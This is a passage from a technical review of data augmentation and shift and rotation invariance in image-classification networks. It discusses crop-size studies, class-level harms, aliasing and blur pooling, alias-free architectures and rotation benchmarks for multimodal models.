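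This mismatch in object size lowers accuracy, because a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters at every position) has no built-in way of treating a large dog and a small dog alike. Touvron and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, on crops resized to 224 pixels. It classified 77.0% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly at 224 pixels. On larger versions of the test pictures, the same network's accuracy rose to 78.4% at 288 pixels, then fell to 76.6% at 448. Going from 224 to 288 enlarges objects by a factor of 1.29, close to the 1.25 needed to cancel the mismatch.

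Larger test pictures also contain more detail, so that gain might not come entirely from matching the sizes. But training on 160-pixel crops also gave better results than training on 224-pixel ones when the test pictures were held at 224 pixels, which is hard to explain by extra detail. Accuracy eventually falls because bigger pictures change the typical values that reach the network's last layers, which had only learned to deal with the old values. Retraining just the end of the network at the new size brought accuracy to 79.8% on 320-pixel test pictures.

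### The same range with different frequencies

Bouchacourt and colleagues tested how much the frequency of each crop area matters. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with random resized crop. They kept the range of crop areas at 8% to 100% and changed only how often each area came up, using a family of distributions with one adjustable number, $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the draw is uniform, as in the standard setting, and increasing $\beta$ makes small crops more common. The average areas below follow from their formula.

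| $\beta$ | Average share of the photograph in the crop | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 69.3% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 70.2% |
| 1 (standard) | 54% | 70.1% |
| 2 | 39% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 31% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 16% | 63.7% |

Without any augmentation, the same network reached 63.5%. Drawing mostly small crops therefore removed almost all the benefit of augmentation, even though the standard setting could also produce every one of those crops.

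Bouchacourt and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Large crops keep objects near their test size, but if nearly all crops are large, the network sees too little variety in size. Small crops add variety but increase the mismatch between training and test sizes. The standard setting does well on this test, but the table shows that $\beta = 0.5$ does equally well to within measurement error.

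### Taking the random crop apart

Random resized crop changes an object's size and position at once. To find out which change matters, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with each one separately, repeating every run from five random starting points.

| Alteration in training | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Crop of random size, always central | 67.8% |
| Crop of fixed size, random position | 67.9% |
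| Shift of up to 30% | 69.1% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then central crop of random size | 69.3% |
| Random resized crop | 70.1% |

Shifts of up to 30% of the picture's width and height recovered 86% of the gain from the full random crop. They did better than the fixed-size crop, probably because they moved the picture further. Along the shorter side, the shifts moved it up to 77 pixels from its central position, while the fixed-size crop moved it at most 16. Adding size changes to the shifts gained only another 0.2 points.

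The researchers conclude that random resized crop works mostly because it shifts the image. They find this surprising, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and should already handle shifts reasonably well. But changing only the size recovered two thirds of the gain, so the two changes seem to have much the same effect, and their contributions can't be separated. A 30% shift also pushes part of a large object out of the frame, so some of the improvement may come from training on incomplete objects, which random crops also provide.

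Shifting was the part of the random crop that helped most, which is hard to reconcile with the view that augmentation works by imitating real photographs. The main object in an ImageNet photograph is nearly always close to the centre. A uniform shift of up to 30% has a standard deviation of about 17% of the picture's width, far more than the 5% measured for real positions. The validation photographs have the same centred subjects as the training ones, so shifting makes the training pictures much less like the test pictures.

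### What the network picks up from the photographs themselves

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network has become less sensitive to a transformation. For this, Bouchacourt and colleagues looked at the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final scores, called an embedding. They compared the embedding of a picture with that of its altered copy, using the cosine distance $d$, which depends on the angle between the two lists. To give $d$ a scale, they divided by $b$, the distance between two unrelated pictures:

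$$\text{invariance} = \frac{b - d}{b}$$

A value of 1 means the alteration left the embedding unchanged, and 0 means the altered copy is no more similar to its original than an unrelated picture is. This differs from consistency, because an embedding can move a lot without changing the category the network outputs.

They compared trained and untrained versions of ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and has less built-in structure for handling shifts. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes of appearance such as brightness. It did not change their average invariance to zooming in, and it reduced their invariance to rotation and shear.

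Training with random crops and mirroring increased shift invariance only slightly. It hardly increased invariance to zoom, even though nearly every random crop is a zoom. The networks therefore learned most of their invariance from the variety in the photographs. The vision transformer was also slightly more invariant to shifts than ResNet-18, which suggests that the built-in structure of convolutional networks contributes less to shift invariance than engineers often assume.

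The fall in invariance to rotation is only indirect evidence that most photographs are upright. If they are, the direction in which things point is useful information, and a network has no reason to learn to ignore it. The result doesn't show whether the camera's typical tilt is 2° or 8°.

### What separates two photographs of the same thing

The most ambitious part of Bouchacourt and colleagues' study asks which transformations actually account for the differences between real photographs. If dogs in photographs differed mainly in tilt, then rotating one picture of a dog should make it more similar to another. They turned this idea into a score. For two photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the same category, a transformation $t$ and a network's embedding $g$, the score is the relative change in similarity:

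$$\frac{\text{sim}\big(g(x_1), g(t(x_2))\big) - \text{sim}\big(g(x_1), g(x_2)\big)}{\text{sim}\big(g(x_1), g(x_2)\big)}$$

They computed the score for 1,000 pairs in each category. The embedding came from a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation, because if a network's embedding didn't change at all under a transformation, that transformation would always score zero. The candidate transformations came largely from AutoAugment, a method that searches automatically for useful augmentations. The geometric ones included rotation, shear, shift and zoom, and the others included changes to colour, contrast, sharpness and the number of brightness levels. Each was tested at several strengths.

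No transformation made pairs more similar across all categories. The best one overall, reducing the number of brightness levels, raised similarity by 0.02%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Choosing the best transformation for each category separately raised similarity by 3.4% on average. Of these transformations, 78% changed appearance and 22% changed geometry. Among geometric options alone, leaving the picture unchanged was best for 64% of categories.

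Rotation did rank first for a few categories, mainly velvet, wool, handkerchiefs and envelopes. This makes sense, as fabric has no right way up. Categories with related meanings tended to rank the transformations similarly. The standard practice of applying one set of random alterations to every category therefore fits ImageNet poorly, at least by this measure. However, accuracy didn't improve significantly when Bouchacourt and colleagues gave each category its own augmentation.

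The 78% doesn't measure how much of the variation in photographs is a matter of appearance, because the search could only choose from the transformations in its pool, and all of these act on a flat picture. A photograph of a mug from above and one from the side differ mainly in viewpoint, but the pool had no transformation that changes viewpoint. The researchers acknowledge that the method has limited ability to capture realistic changes in what a picture shows, so they rely on comparisons between transformations. Even the best transformation for a category closed only a small part of the distance between its photographs.

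The score may also underrate geometry because it averages the effect of a transformation over all the pairs in a category. Suppose one dog stands left of centre and another stands right of centre. Shifting the first image to the right brings it closer to the second, but the same shift increases the difference when the positions are reversed. Position could therefore account for much of the difference within each pair, and shifting would still score badly on average. Many changes of appearance have no such direction. For example, reducing the number of brightness levels simplifies every picture in the same way. A fairer search would choose the best shift or rotation for each pair.

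The search is good evidence that shifts, zooms and rotations don't cover the variety in ImageNet and that different categories vary in different ways. It's much weaker evidence about how much of that variety is in appearance and how much is in geometry.

### Categories that lose out

If categories vary in different ways, a single setting for all of them should suit some better than others. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared five networks trained with random resized crop to five trained without it, for a total of 25 pairs. On average, 12.3% of categories did worse with the crop, even though overall accuracy was 6.6 points higher. The largest losses were 22 points for cassette players and 21 for the swimsuit category "maillot".

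ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per category, so one photograph changes a category's accuracy by two percentage points, and some categories will appear to do worse by chance. Far fewer categories, 17 of the 1,000, did worse in more than 70% of the comparisons. They include academic gowns, missiles, digital watches, barn spiders and mashed potato, and the researchers found no pattern among them.

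Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, showed that the damage can carry over to other tasks. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then used it on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Adding random crops to the ImageNet training reduced accuracy on one iNaturalist category from 70% to 30%. That category is one of thousands and was presumably chosen because the effect was so large, so the result shows how bad the harm can get but gives little indication of how common it is. Balestriero and colleagues argue that the search for higher average accuracy has produced models that do worse on some categories without anyone noticing.

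*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the reported harm came from ImageNet's labels. The dataset gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show several things, and some categories are nearly the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The researchers trained ResNet-50 with different minimum crop sizes. For each category, they measured how far accuracy at the standard minimum of 8% fell below the best accuracy at any setting, using first the original labels and then a revised set that accepts any plausible answer.

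Accuracy fell by more than 4 points in 83 categories under the original labels, but in only 37 under the revised ones, where no category lost more than 11 points. For barn spiders, accuracy under the original labels fell from 63% to 47% as the crops got stronger. The strongest crops gave the best result under the revised labels, so the network had apparently moved from one acceptable answer to another.

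Both counts could still be somewhat off. Comparing the standard setting with the best of several others can never show a gain, so chance will create some small drops. The revised labels could cause the opposite error, because the people who made them chose from suggestions generated by large vision models. If random cropping had given those models similar biases, the revised labels might count some real mistakes as correct.

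The remaining effect has a plausible mechanism. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but it is still labelled "car" in training. The network learns to classify wheels as cars, so it misclassifies more photographs in the "wheel" category. Similarly, a crop from a picture of an academic gown may show only the square cap worn with it. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions in the worst-affected categories, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable. About 53% were between similar objects such as frying pans and woks, 21% between things that often appear together, and 16% between categories that are practically the same. The other 10% were between unrelated things such as bath towels and pillows, and are the most worrying because neither the labels nor the scene explains them.

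The car and wheel example also explains why an earlier remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning off random crops for the categories whose accuracy they had reduced. This protects the photographs of wheels, but the network still trains on crops of cars that look like wheels, which caused the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated it, average accuracy on the 50 worst-affected categories fell from 53.9% to 43.0%. They then used milder crops on the categories that the network had begun to output too often, such as "car". Changing 50 of these categories raised accuracy on the affected ones to 56.3%, and overall accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 76.7%.

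That recovers a little under half of what the affected categories could gain. With a minimum crop area of 60% for every category, the affected ones reached 59.1%, but overall accuracy dropped to 74.7%. The researchers also chose which categories to change by counting errors on the same validation photographs they used to report accuracy, so the method might do slightly worse on new pictures. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) instead treats training as a game between two players, and reports that this limits how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies between categories.

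The mismatch in object size is unlikely to be the main cause of this harm, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained on 176-pixel crops and tested at 224 pixels, which removes most of the average difference in size. The harm comes from small crops whose contents no longer match the image's label.

### Does augmentation need to be realistic?

Even if the usual settings match real variation poorly, a defender of standard augmentation can argue that it works as a regulariser, meaning anything that discourages a network from memorising its training set. *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (Hernández-García and König, 2019) made an early case for this view. It compared augmentation with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Networks trained with augmentation alone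 adapted more easily to new designs and to different amounts of data, whereas the other two methods needed careful tuning each time.

The most striking support comes from an experiment in which Geiping and colleagues knew that the augmentation was unrealistic. They took one picture from each of CIFAR-10's ten categories and built a dataset in which each category contained only rotated versions of its one picture. The network had to identify which of the ten pictures it was looking at, at angles not seen in training. No rotation can turn a picture into a cropped or mirrored version of itself, so cropped and mirrored copies could never occur in this dataset. Both helped anyway, and random crops helped enormously. They were especially useful when the network was tested on rotated versions of new CIFAR-10 pictures.

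Geiping and colleagues also worked out how many real photographs an augmentation is worth. They trained networks on different amounts of data, with and without augmentation, and fitted a curve to the accuracy in each case. If $A_{\text{plain}}(n)$ is the accuracy from $n$ photographs without augmentation and $A_{\text{aug}}(n)$ is the accuracy with it, then the number of extra photographs it's worth is

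$$A_{\text{plain}}^{-1}\big(A_{\text{aug}}(n)\big) - n$$

In words, find how many photographs plain training would need to reach the same accuracy and subtract the number already there.

One augmentation they tested was TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen change of geometry or appearance in addition to cropping and mirroring. With 50,000 training images, it helped about as much as adding 100,000 more images. Its benefit also shrank fastest as the dataset grew. Mirroring alone helped less at first but kept helping for longer, up to about 350,000 images by their fitted curve, which extends beyond the roughly 200,000 images they had. Their explanation is that varied but unrealistic copies are a good substitute for data when it is scarce, but become a hindrance once there are enough real photographs to show what the world looks like.

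One experiment separated variety from realism by replacing every training image with a single TrivialAugment copy. The network saw as many pictures as before, but they were less realistic, and its accuracy on images from the same source fell. Adding more copies of each image, all different, raised accuracy well above its level with the original images. On a test set from a slightly different source, training on even the single copies gave better accuracy than training on the originals once there were more than 75,000 of them, so a lack of realism does less harm when the test pictures differ slightly from the training set.

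The most recent theory also treats augmentation as a compromise. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, start from a known limit on overfitting. Let the gap be the difference between a network's average loss on new data and its loss on the $n$ examples that it trained on. Then

$$|\text{gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2c^2}{n}\, I(S;\theta)}$$

where $c$ describes how widely the loss can vary. $I(S;\theta)$ is the mutual information between the training set $S$ and the network's numbers $\theta$, which measures how much one could learn about the particular training examples by inspecting the trained network. The less it has memorised, the smaller the gap must be.

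With augmentation, their version of the limit has three parts. The first grows with the difference between the original and the altered data, the second reflects how much the network retains about its original examples, and the third reflects how sensitive the network is to the particular alterations drawn. They relate all three to the group diameter, their term for the furthest that any allowed transformation can move an input. A larger diameter reduces memorising but makes the data less realistic, so they expect moderate values to work best.

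This supports the regularisation argument, but realism still matters because the formula explicitly includes the harm from unrealistic copies. The support is fairly limited, however. Bouyahia and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST and FashionMNIST, collections of small grey pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, which are much simpler than photographs. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good accuracy, because a network can do equally badly on old and new data.

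The diameter also depends only on the largest change allowed, regardless of how often it occurs. The six crop settings that Bouchacourt and colleagues tried all have the same range and so the same diameter, yet their accuracy varied from 63.7% to 70.2%. An engineer couldn't use the diameter to tell the best of them from the worst.

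## Do models trained this way become invariant to the same changes?

Training on shifted and rescaled copies of images makes a network less sensitive to shifts and rescaling, but mainly on images that resemble its training images. On other images, shifting the image by a single pixel often changes the network's answer. This matters because engineers use augmentation not only to reduce overfitting but also to keep the answer from depending on where an object is in the frame.

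### Moving the picture by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks that had already finished training, three from PyTorch and three from Keras, another software library. They drew 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set, made two versions of each that differed by one pixel, and counted how often the network's top category changed. They made the pairs in four ways:

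- Cut out a random square, as random resized crop does, and resize it to 224 by 224 pixels. For the other version, move the square by one pixel diagonally before resizing.
- Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels and place it somewhere in a black frame of 224 by 224 pixels. For the other version, move it by one pixel.
- Do the same, but fill the frame with a smooth continuation of the picture's colours.
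- Leave the small picture where it is in the black frame and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

A person can't tell the two versions apart in any of these cases. The table gives the share of photographs for which the network's answer changed.

| Network | Crop moved by one pixel | Small picture on black moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
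| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |

Across all the tests, the rate reached about 30%. Azulay and Weiss fixed the change in advance rather than searching for a shift that would fool the network, so these failures could happen by accident.

The 6% for crops is more informative than the 30% because the networks had trained on this kind of variation. Random resized crop is about as likely to produce one crop as its neighbour one pixel away, yet the networks' predictions still changed for one photograph in sixteen. The two versions of ResNet-50 have essentially the same architecture, so the gap between them suggests that details of training also matter.

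One objection to the black frames is that the networks had never trained on small pictures surrounded by black. Azulay and Weiss accept this and distinguish two kinds of invariance. A fully invariant classifier gives the same answer wherever a pattern appears, even if the pattern is new to it, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns similar to its training examples. Their results rule out full invariance. To test for partial invariance, they varied the size of the embedded picture. At about 220 pixels, close to the size the networks were designed for, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, it did so about 30% of the time in the more modern networks.

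### Typical and unusual photographs

Small embedded pictures differ from training photographs in several ways at once, so Azulay and Weiss also tested the idea on 1,000 ordinary validation photographs without frames. For each one, they used ResNet-50's embeddings to find the ten most similar training photographs. They called a photograph typical if it closely matched those ten. A centred close-up of a dog's face is typical, unlike a photograph of the same dog at a distance among other objects.

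Shifting the crop by one pixel almost never changed the prediction for the most typical photographs, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. All three networks in this test showed this pattern.

Low confidence could explain part of this sensitivity. If a network gives two categories nearly equal scores, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order, and unusual photographs probably produce more near-ties. But Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the top category's probability changed, and the change was larger for unusual photographs too. One network's confidence predicted how sensitive the other networks would be, but less well than similarity to the training set did.

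A plausible reason is that the training formula averages the loss only over altered copies of the $n$ training photographs. A network can make that loss small by handling shifts of centred, close-up dogs. Random resized crop can only make an object larger relative to the frame. Small and distant objects are rare in ImageNet because of the photographer's bias, and drawing more crops doesn't make them more common.

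### More augmentation of the same kind

Azulay and Weiss found that widening the training range with augmentation made networks less sensitive to one-pixel shifts mainly at the image sizes the augmentation covered. They trained three versions of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one on pictures shrunk and moved around on a black background, and one on pictures enlarged and cropped. They then tested the networks with one-pixel shifts at many sizes. They found no sign that a network trained on shifts of small pictures had learned a general rule about shifts.

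A model's predictions can still be quite unstable within the range of changes it was trained on. Sandru, Georgescu and Ionescu (2022), in *Feature-level augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks to affine transformations*, trained networks on random shifts of up to 15 pixels, rotations of up to 15° and rescaling by factors between 0.4 and 1.15. They then shifted, rotated or rescaled each test image over a similar range, in steps of one pixel, one degree or 0.025 in scale, and counted how often the predicted label changed from one step to the next.

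| Network and dataset | One-pixel step | One-degree step | 0.025 step in scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 12.9% | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| DenseNet-121, Tiny ImageNet | 9.1% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 5.8% | 6.2% | 10.1% |
| DenseNet-121, Caltech-256 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 7.1% |

A ResNet-18 trained on rotations of up to 15° changed its answer nearly one time in six when a picture from Tiny ImageNet was rotated by one more degree. Those pictures are only 64 pixels wide and the network got just 71.5% of them right, so its top two scores were presumably close for many of them. Such changes were less than half as common on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Every network in the comparison was trained with augmentation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse they would have been without it.

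Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with heavy augmentation. They then compared its internal responses to a picture with those to an altered copy, relative to its responses to unrelated pictures. By this measure, the deeper layers were no more invariant than the raw pixels. But the measure compares responses position by position. When a picture shifts, a convolutional layer's pattern of responses should shift too, and the measure counts this as a difference even when the layer is working correctly.

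As a remedy, they put several altered copies of each picture into the same training batch and added a term to the loss that penalises differences between the network's responses to them. Invariance then rose with depth in all but the last layer. Training took about 10% longer, and test accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.2%. Ordinary augmentation only trains a network to give the copies the same label, so the network can still represent each copy quite differently. This fits with Bouchacourt and colleagues' finding that random crops added little to the invariance of a network's embeddings.

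### Why the architecture doesn't guarantee it

Convolutional networks need help with shifts, which is odd given their design. They apply the same filters at every position, so shifting the image by one pixel shifts a convolutional layer's responses by one pixel. If the network then averages its responses over all positions, as ResNet-50 does at the end, the average stays the same. Apart from edge effects, a network with only these steps would be invariant to shifts even before training.

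Real networks also subsample. At several points they keep only every second response in each direction, which cuts the number of positions to a quarter and saves a lot of computation. Suppose a filter responds to an eye, and its responses along one row are $(0,0,0,1,0,0,0)$. Keeping the 1st, 3rd, 5th and 7th values gives $(0,0,0,0)$, so the response to the eye is lost. If the picture moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes $(0,0,1,0,0,0,0)$, and keeping the same positions gives $(0,1,0,0)$, which preserves the response.

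After one subsampling step, only shifts by an even number of pixels are guaranteed to give the same result. Zhang measured a version of VGG, an older convolutional network, layer by layer and found that each subsampling step doubled the spacing between these shifts. After five steps, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are guaranteed to give the same result, or one in 1,024 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift. For InceptionResNetV2, one of the Keras networks in the one-pixel tests, Azulay and Weiss put the figure at one in 3,600.

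Subsampling doesn't have to cause this. According to the sampling theorem, a signal can be reconstructed exactly from its samples if the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. Roughly, the samples must be close together compared with the finest detail. When they are too far apart, fine detail shows up as a false coarse pattern, which is called aliasing. For example, if a layer keeps every second value in a row of responses that alternates $1,0,1,0$, the result is all ones or all zeros, depending on which value it keeps first.

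Azulay and Weiss show why the theorem matters for invariance. Write $r(x)$ for the response at position $x$ and $x_i$ for the positions that the network keeps. If the kept values are enough to reconstruct the rest, then

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i)$$

where $B$ is a fixed interpolation function. Adding up over every position gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$$

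because the sum of $B$ is the same constant $K$ for every kept position. The total on the left doesn't change when the picture moves, so the total of the kept values can't change either.

### Blurring first, and what a nonlinearity does to it

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling, which removes detail too fine for the coarser grid. Zhang applied this to several common networks, including their max-pooling layers, which take the largest value in each small neighbourhood and then subsample. For example, max-pooling over pairs of values turns $(0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1)$ into $(0,1,0,1)$, but shifting the input by one place changes the output to $(1,1,1,1)$. Zhang added a blur between taking the maximum and subsampling, which changed the two outputs to $(0.5,1,0.5,1)$ and $(0.75,0.75,0.75,0.75)$. These are much closer together, and their sums are equal.

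On ImageNet, adding a blur filter raised ResNet-50's consistency under shifts by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, with stronger blurs helping more. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers improved consistency by 0.6 points, less than even the weakest blur did.

But much of the problem remained when Azulay and Weiss ran their one-pixel tests on Zhang's networks. A one-pixel shift still changed the network's answer about 15% of the time with small embedded pictures, and up to 20% of the time with ordinary crops of unusual photographs.

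They blame the nonlinearities, the steps between layers that keep the whole network from reducing to a single weighted sum. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In their example, they blur the same two rows as before with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, as in Zhang's strongest filter.

| Step | First row | Row shifted by one | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | (0,0,0,1,0,0,0) | (0,0,1,0,0,0,0) | 1 and 1 |
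| Blur | (0,1,4,6,4,1,0) | (1,4,6,4,1,0,0) | 16 and 16 |
| Keep every second value | (0,4,4,0) | (1,6,1,0) | 8 and 8 |
| Set values up to 5 to zero | (0,0,0,0) | (0,6,0,0) | 0 and 6 |

Because of the blur, both rows still add up to 8 after subsampling. But one row has two 4s, while the other has most of its total in a 6. A threshold of 5 removes both 4s and keeps the 6, so the sums become 0 and 6. The paper calls this step a ReLU with a bias of 5, which would normally also subtract 5 and leave 1 instead of 6, but the two sums would still differ.

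Whether this happens in practice depends on the thresholds the network has learned, so blurring can reduce sensitivity but can't guarantee invariance. The most reliable solution is not to subsample at all. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10. It was about as accurate as an ordinary one, at roughly 80%, and perfectly invariant to shifts, even for pictures of a size it had never trained on. Large photographs would require too much computation, because after five skipped subsampling steps, each layer would have to process 1,024 times as many positions.

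### Networks with built-in guarantees

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes *adaptive polyphase sampling*, which still subsamples but chooses which values to keep based on the picture. There are four ways to keep every second row and every second column, and the layer always picks the set with the largest values. If the picture shifts, the layer picks the same set of values, although they now sit on different rows and columns. This gives 100% consistency for whole-pixel cyclic shifts, which wrap the picture around at its edges.

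Cameras don't produce cyclic shifts, and when Sandru and colleagues tested adaptive sampling on ordinary shifts, it did worse than a standard network. On Caltech-256, ResNet-18's predictions changed after 8.8% of one-pixel shifts with adaptive sampling, compared with 5.8% without it. For one-degree rotations, the rate rose from 6.2% to 9.9%. Zhang's blur reduced the two rates to 4.6% and 4.8%, but lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

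Alias-free networks move the responses to a finer grid before each nonlinearity, to make room for the new fine detail it creates, and then blur that detail away before returning to the coarse grid. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) extended this method to vision transformers. A transformer typically cuts the picture into separate patches, 16 pixels wide for example, so a shift by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. It also adds a code for each patch's position. Michaeli and Soudry dropped the position codes, replaced the patches with gradual, blurred subsampling, and used a form of attention (the step in which patches exchange information) that relies on totals over the whole picture.

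Their smaller network kept its answer under 99.2% of random whole-pixel cyclic shifts, compared with 83.7% for the standard version, and was equally accurate. The methods differ more on half-pixel shifts, where the alias-free network kept its answer 98.7% of the time and a version with adaptive polyphase sampling did so 87.5% of the time. Michaeli and Soudry also report that the alias-free network did better than similar models on realistic shifts, though it needs more computation.

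### Shifts that a camera could produce

Shifman and Weiss asked how much of this carries over to realistic shifts, and whether training on huge datasets has made special architectures unnecessary. They resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped a 224 by 224 square from each, and moved the square, which imitates a very slight turn of the camera. They chose photographs in which the object stayed fully in view wherever the square was.

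They checked two outputs, the label and the nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour is the most similar picture among 1,300 others from the same category, according to the network's embedding. The table shows how many photographs kept the same output under every shift up to a given size. This measures stability rather than worst-case accuracy, so a wrong answer can still count as stable.

| Model | Same label, up to 1 pixel | Same neighbour, up to 1 pixel | Same label, up to 9 pixels | Same neighbour, up to 9 pixels |
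|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 46.3% | 69.8% | 10.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94.4% | 65.6% | 85.7% | 29.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4% | 57.0% | 65.3% | 22.2% |
| DINOv2 | 93.5% | 62.4% | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Alias-free network | 97.3% | 89.8% | 87.7% | 55.0% |

DINOv2 is a large vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images, and OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-caption pairs. ConvNeXt-L is a large, modern convolutional network trained only on ImageNet.

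For DINOv2, at least one shift of up to one pixel changed the label of 6.5% of the photographs and the nearest neighbour of 37.6%. The paper's headline claim that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of test images refers to the neighbours. Keeping the same nearest neighbour is a demanding test because, among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the one in question, and a tiny change in the embedding can reorder them. This would affect an image search engine but usually not a classifier. With a single random shift instead of the worst one, DINOv2 kept its label 97.6% of the time.

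The alias-free network did best in every column, but the new pixels at the border still changed its nearest neighbour for one photograph in ten, even though a one-pixel shift replaces less than half a percent of the picture. The network also classified fewer photographs correctly than DINOv2 (74.9% against 84.1%).

### Choosing the crop at test time

Shifman and Weiss's own solution changes the network's input and leaves the network as it is. Their method scores every possible crop of a certain size using only the pixels in that crop, then passes the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the picture shifts by a pixel, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives identical pixels and must give the same answer.

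The score doesn't need to find the object. One version multiplies each crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, and works about as well as one that looks for large blobs. All that can go wrong is that the winning crop lies at the edge and drops out of the picture. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, crops $k$ pixels wide and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the share of pictures that keep the same output is at least

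$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

if the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere. They used 140-pixel crops of 224-pixel pictures. For one-pixel shifts, the formula gives $(83/87)^2$, or 91.0%.

The measured results were better because a network often gives the same output for two different crops. With DINOv2, about 95% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour under every one-pixel shift, up from 62.4%, and about 98.7% kept their label. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7% with the random score and to 82.4% with the blob score, slightly more than the 1% reported in the paper's abstract. The loss is surprisingly small, given that a 140-pixel crop contains only 39% of the picture.

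Larger crops would preserve more accuracy but weaken the guarantee, to 78% for the usual 224-pixel crop of a 256-pixel picture. The guarantee also falls quickly for larger shifts, to 42% at nine pixels, and it doesn't cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which a real camera would nearly always produce.

A variant of the method achieves 100% consistency under whole-pixel cyclic shifts without any training, and DINOv2 stays 83.9% accurate. A simple selection rule can therefore get a perfect score, which suggests that cyclic tests are a poor guide to how a network will behave on images from a real camera.

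### Recognising a rotated object and naming the rotation

Recent tests of large models have concentrated on rotation, mostly by quarter or half turns, which are well beyond the range of standard augmentation. *What DINO saw* (2026) used a simple classifier on DINOv2's features to divide pictures into labelled regions, such as "dog" and "sofa". When the researchers rotated each picture by 90°, computed its features and rotated those back, the overlap between the predicted and correct regions fell from 0.76 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. The overlap stayed at 0.76 after a cyclic shift. Some of the loss under rotation may come from the classifier, which was presumably trained only on upright pictures.

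Most tests of multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, measure something other than invariance. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) showed models photographs rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked them to identify the rotation. People got 97% to 99% right. GPT-5 correctly identified every upright photograph and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% of those at 90° and 59% of those at 270°. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better on quarter turns. On average, these quarter-turn scores are about what a model would get by noticing that the picture is on its side and guessing the direction.

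This is a weakness in spatial reasoning, not a lack of invariance. A perfectly invariant model would produce the same output at all four angles, so it could only guess the rotation and would score 25%. A model may well recognise a sideways dog without knowing which way it has been turned. The training signals are also opposed, because augmentation keeps the label "dog" at every angle, while training a model to name the rotation requires a different label for each angle. Niu and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to name the rotation using 1,000 photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but whenever its accuracy rose at 90° it fell at 270°, and vice versa.

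*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer to testing invariance. It shows a model two characters and asks whether rotating one would give the other. GPT-5.2 correctly identified 53% of the rotated pairs in Times New Roman and 70% of the handwritten ones, which came from many scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 79% and 55%. Both rarely mistook different characters for rotations of each other. In a separate test with quarter and half turns, models did well on photographs and much worse on sketches. The paper concludes that they rely on a picture's content rather than its geometry. If so, they recognise the contents of rotated photographs fairly well and have trouble mainly when there is little to recognise besides shape.

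Predicting the result of a rotation is even harder. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested six open models on predicting what a piece of text would look like after a half turn. None got more than 3% right with any of five wordings of the question. People might find this difficult too, and the task has little to do with recognising an object photographed at an angle.

### Has scale reduced the problem?

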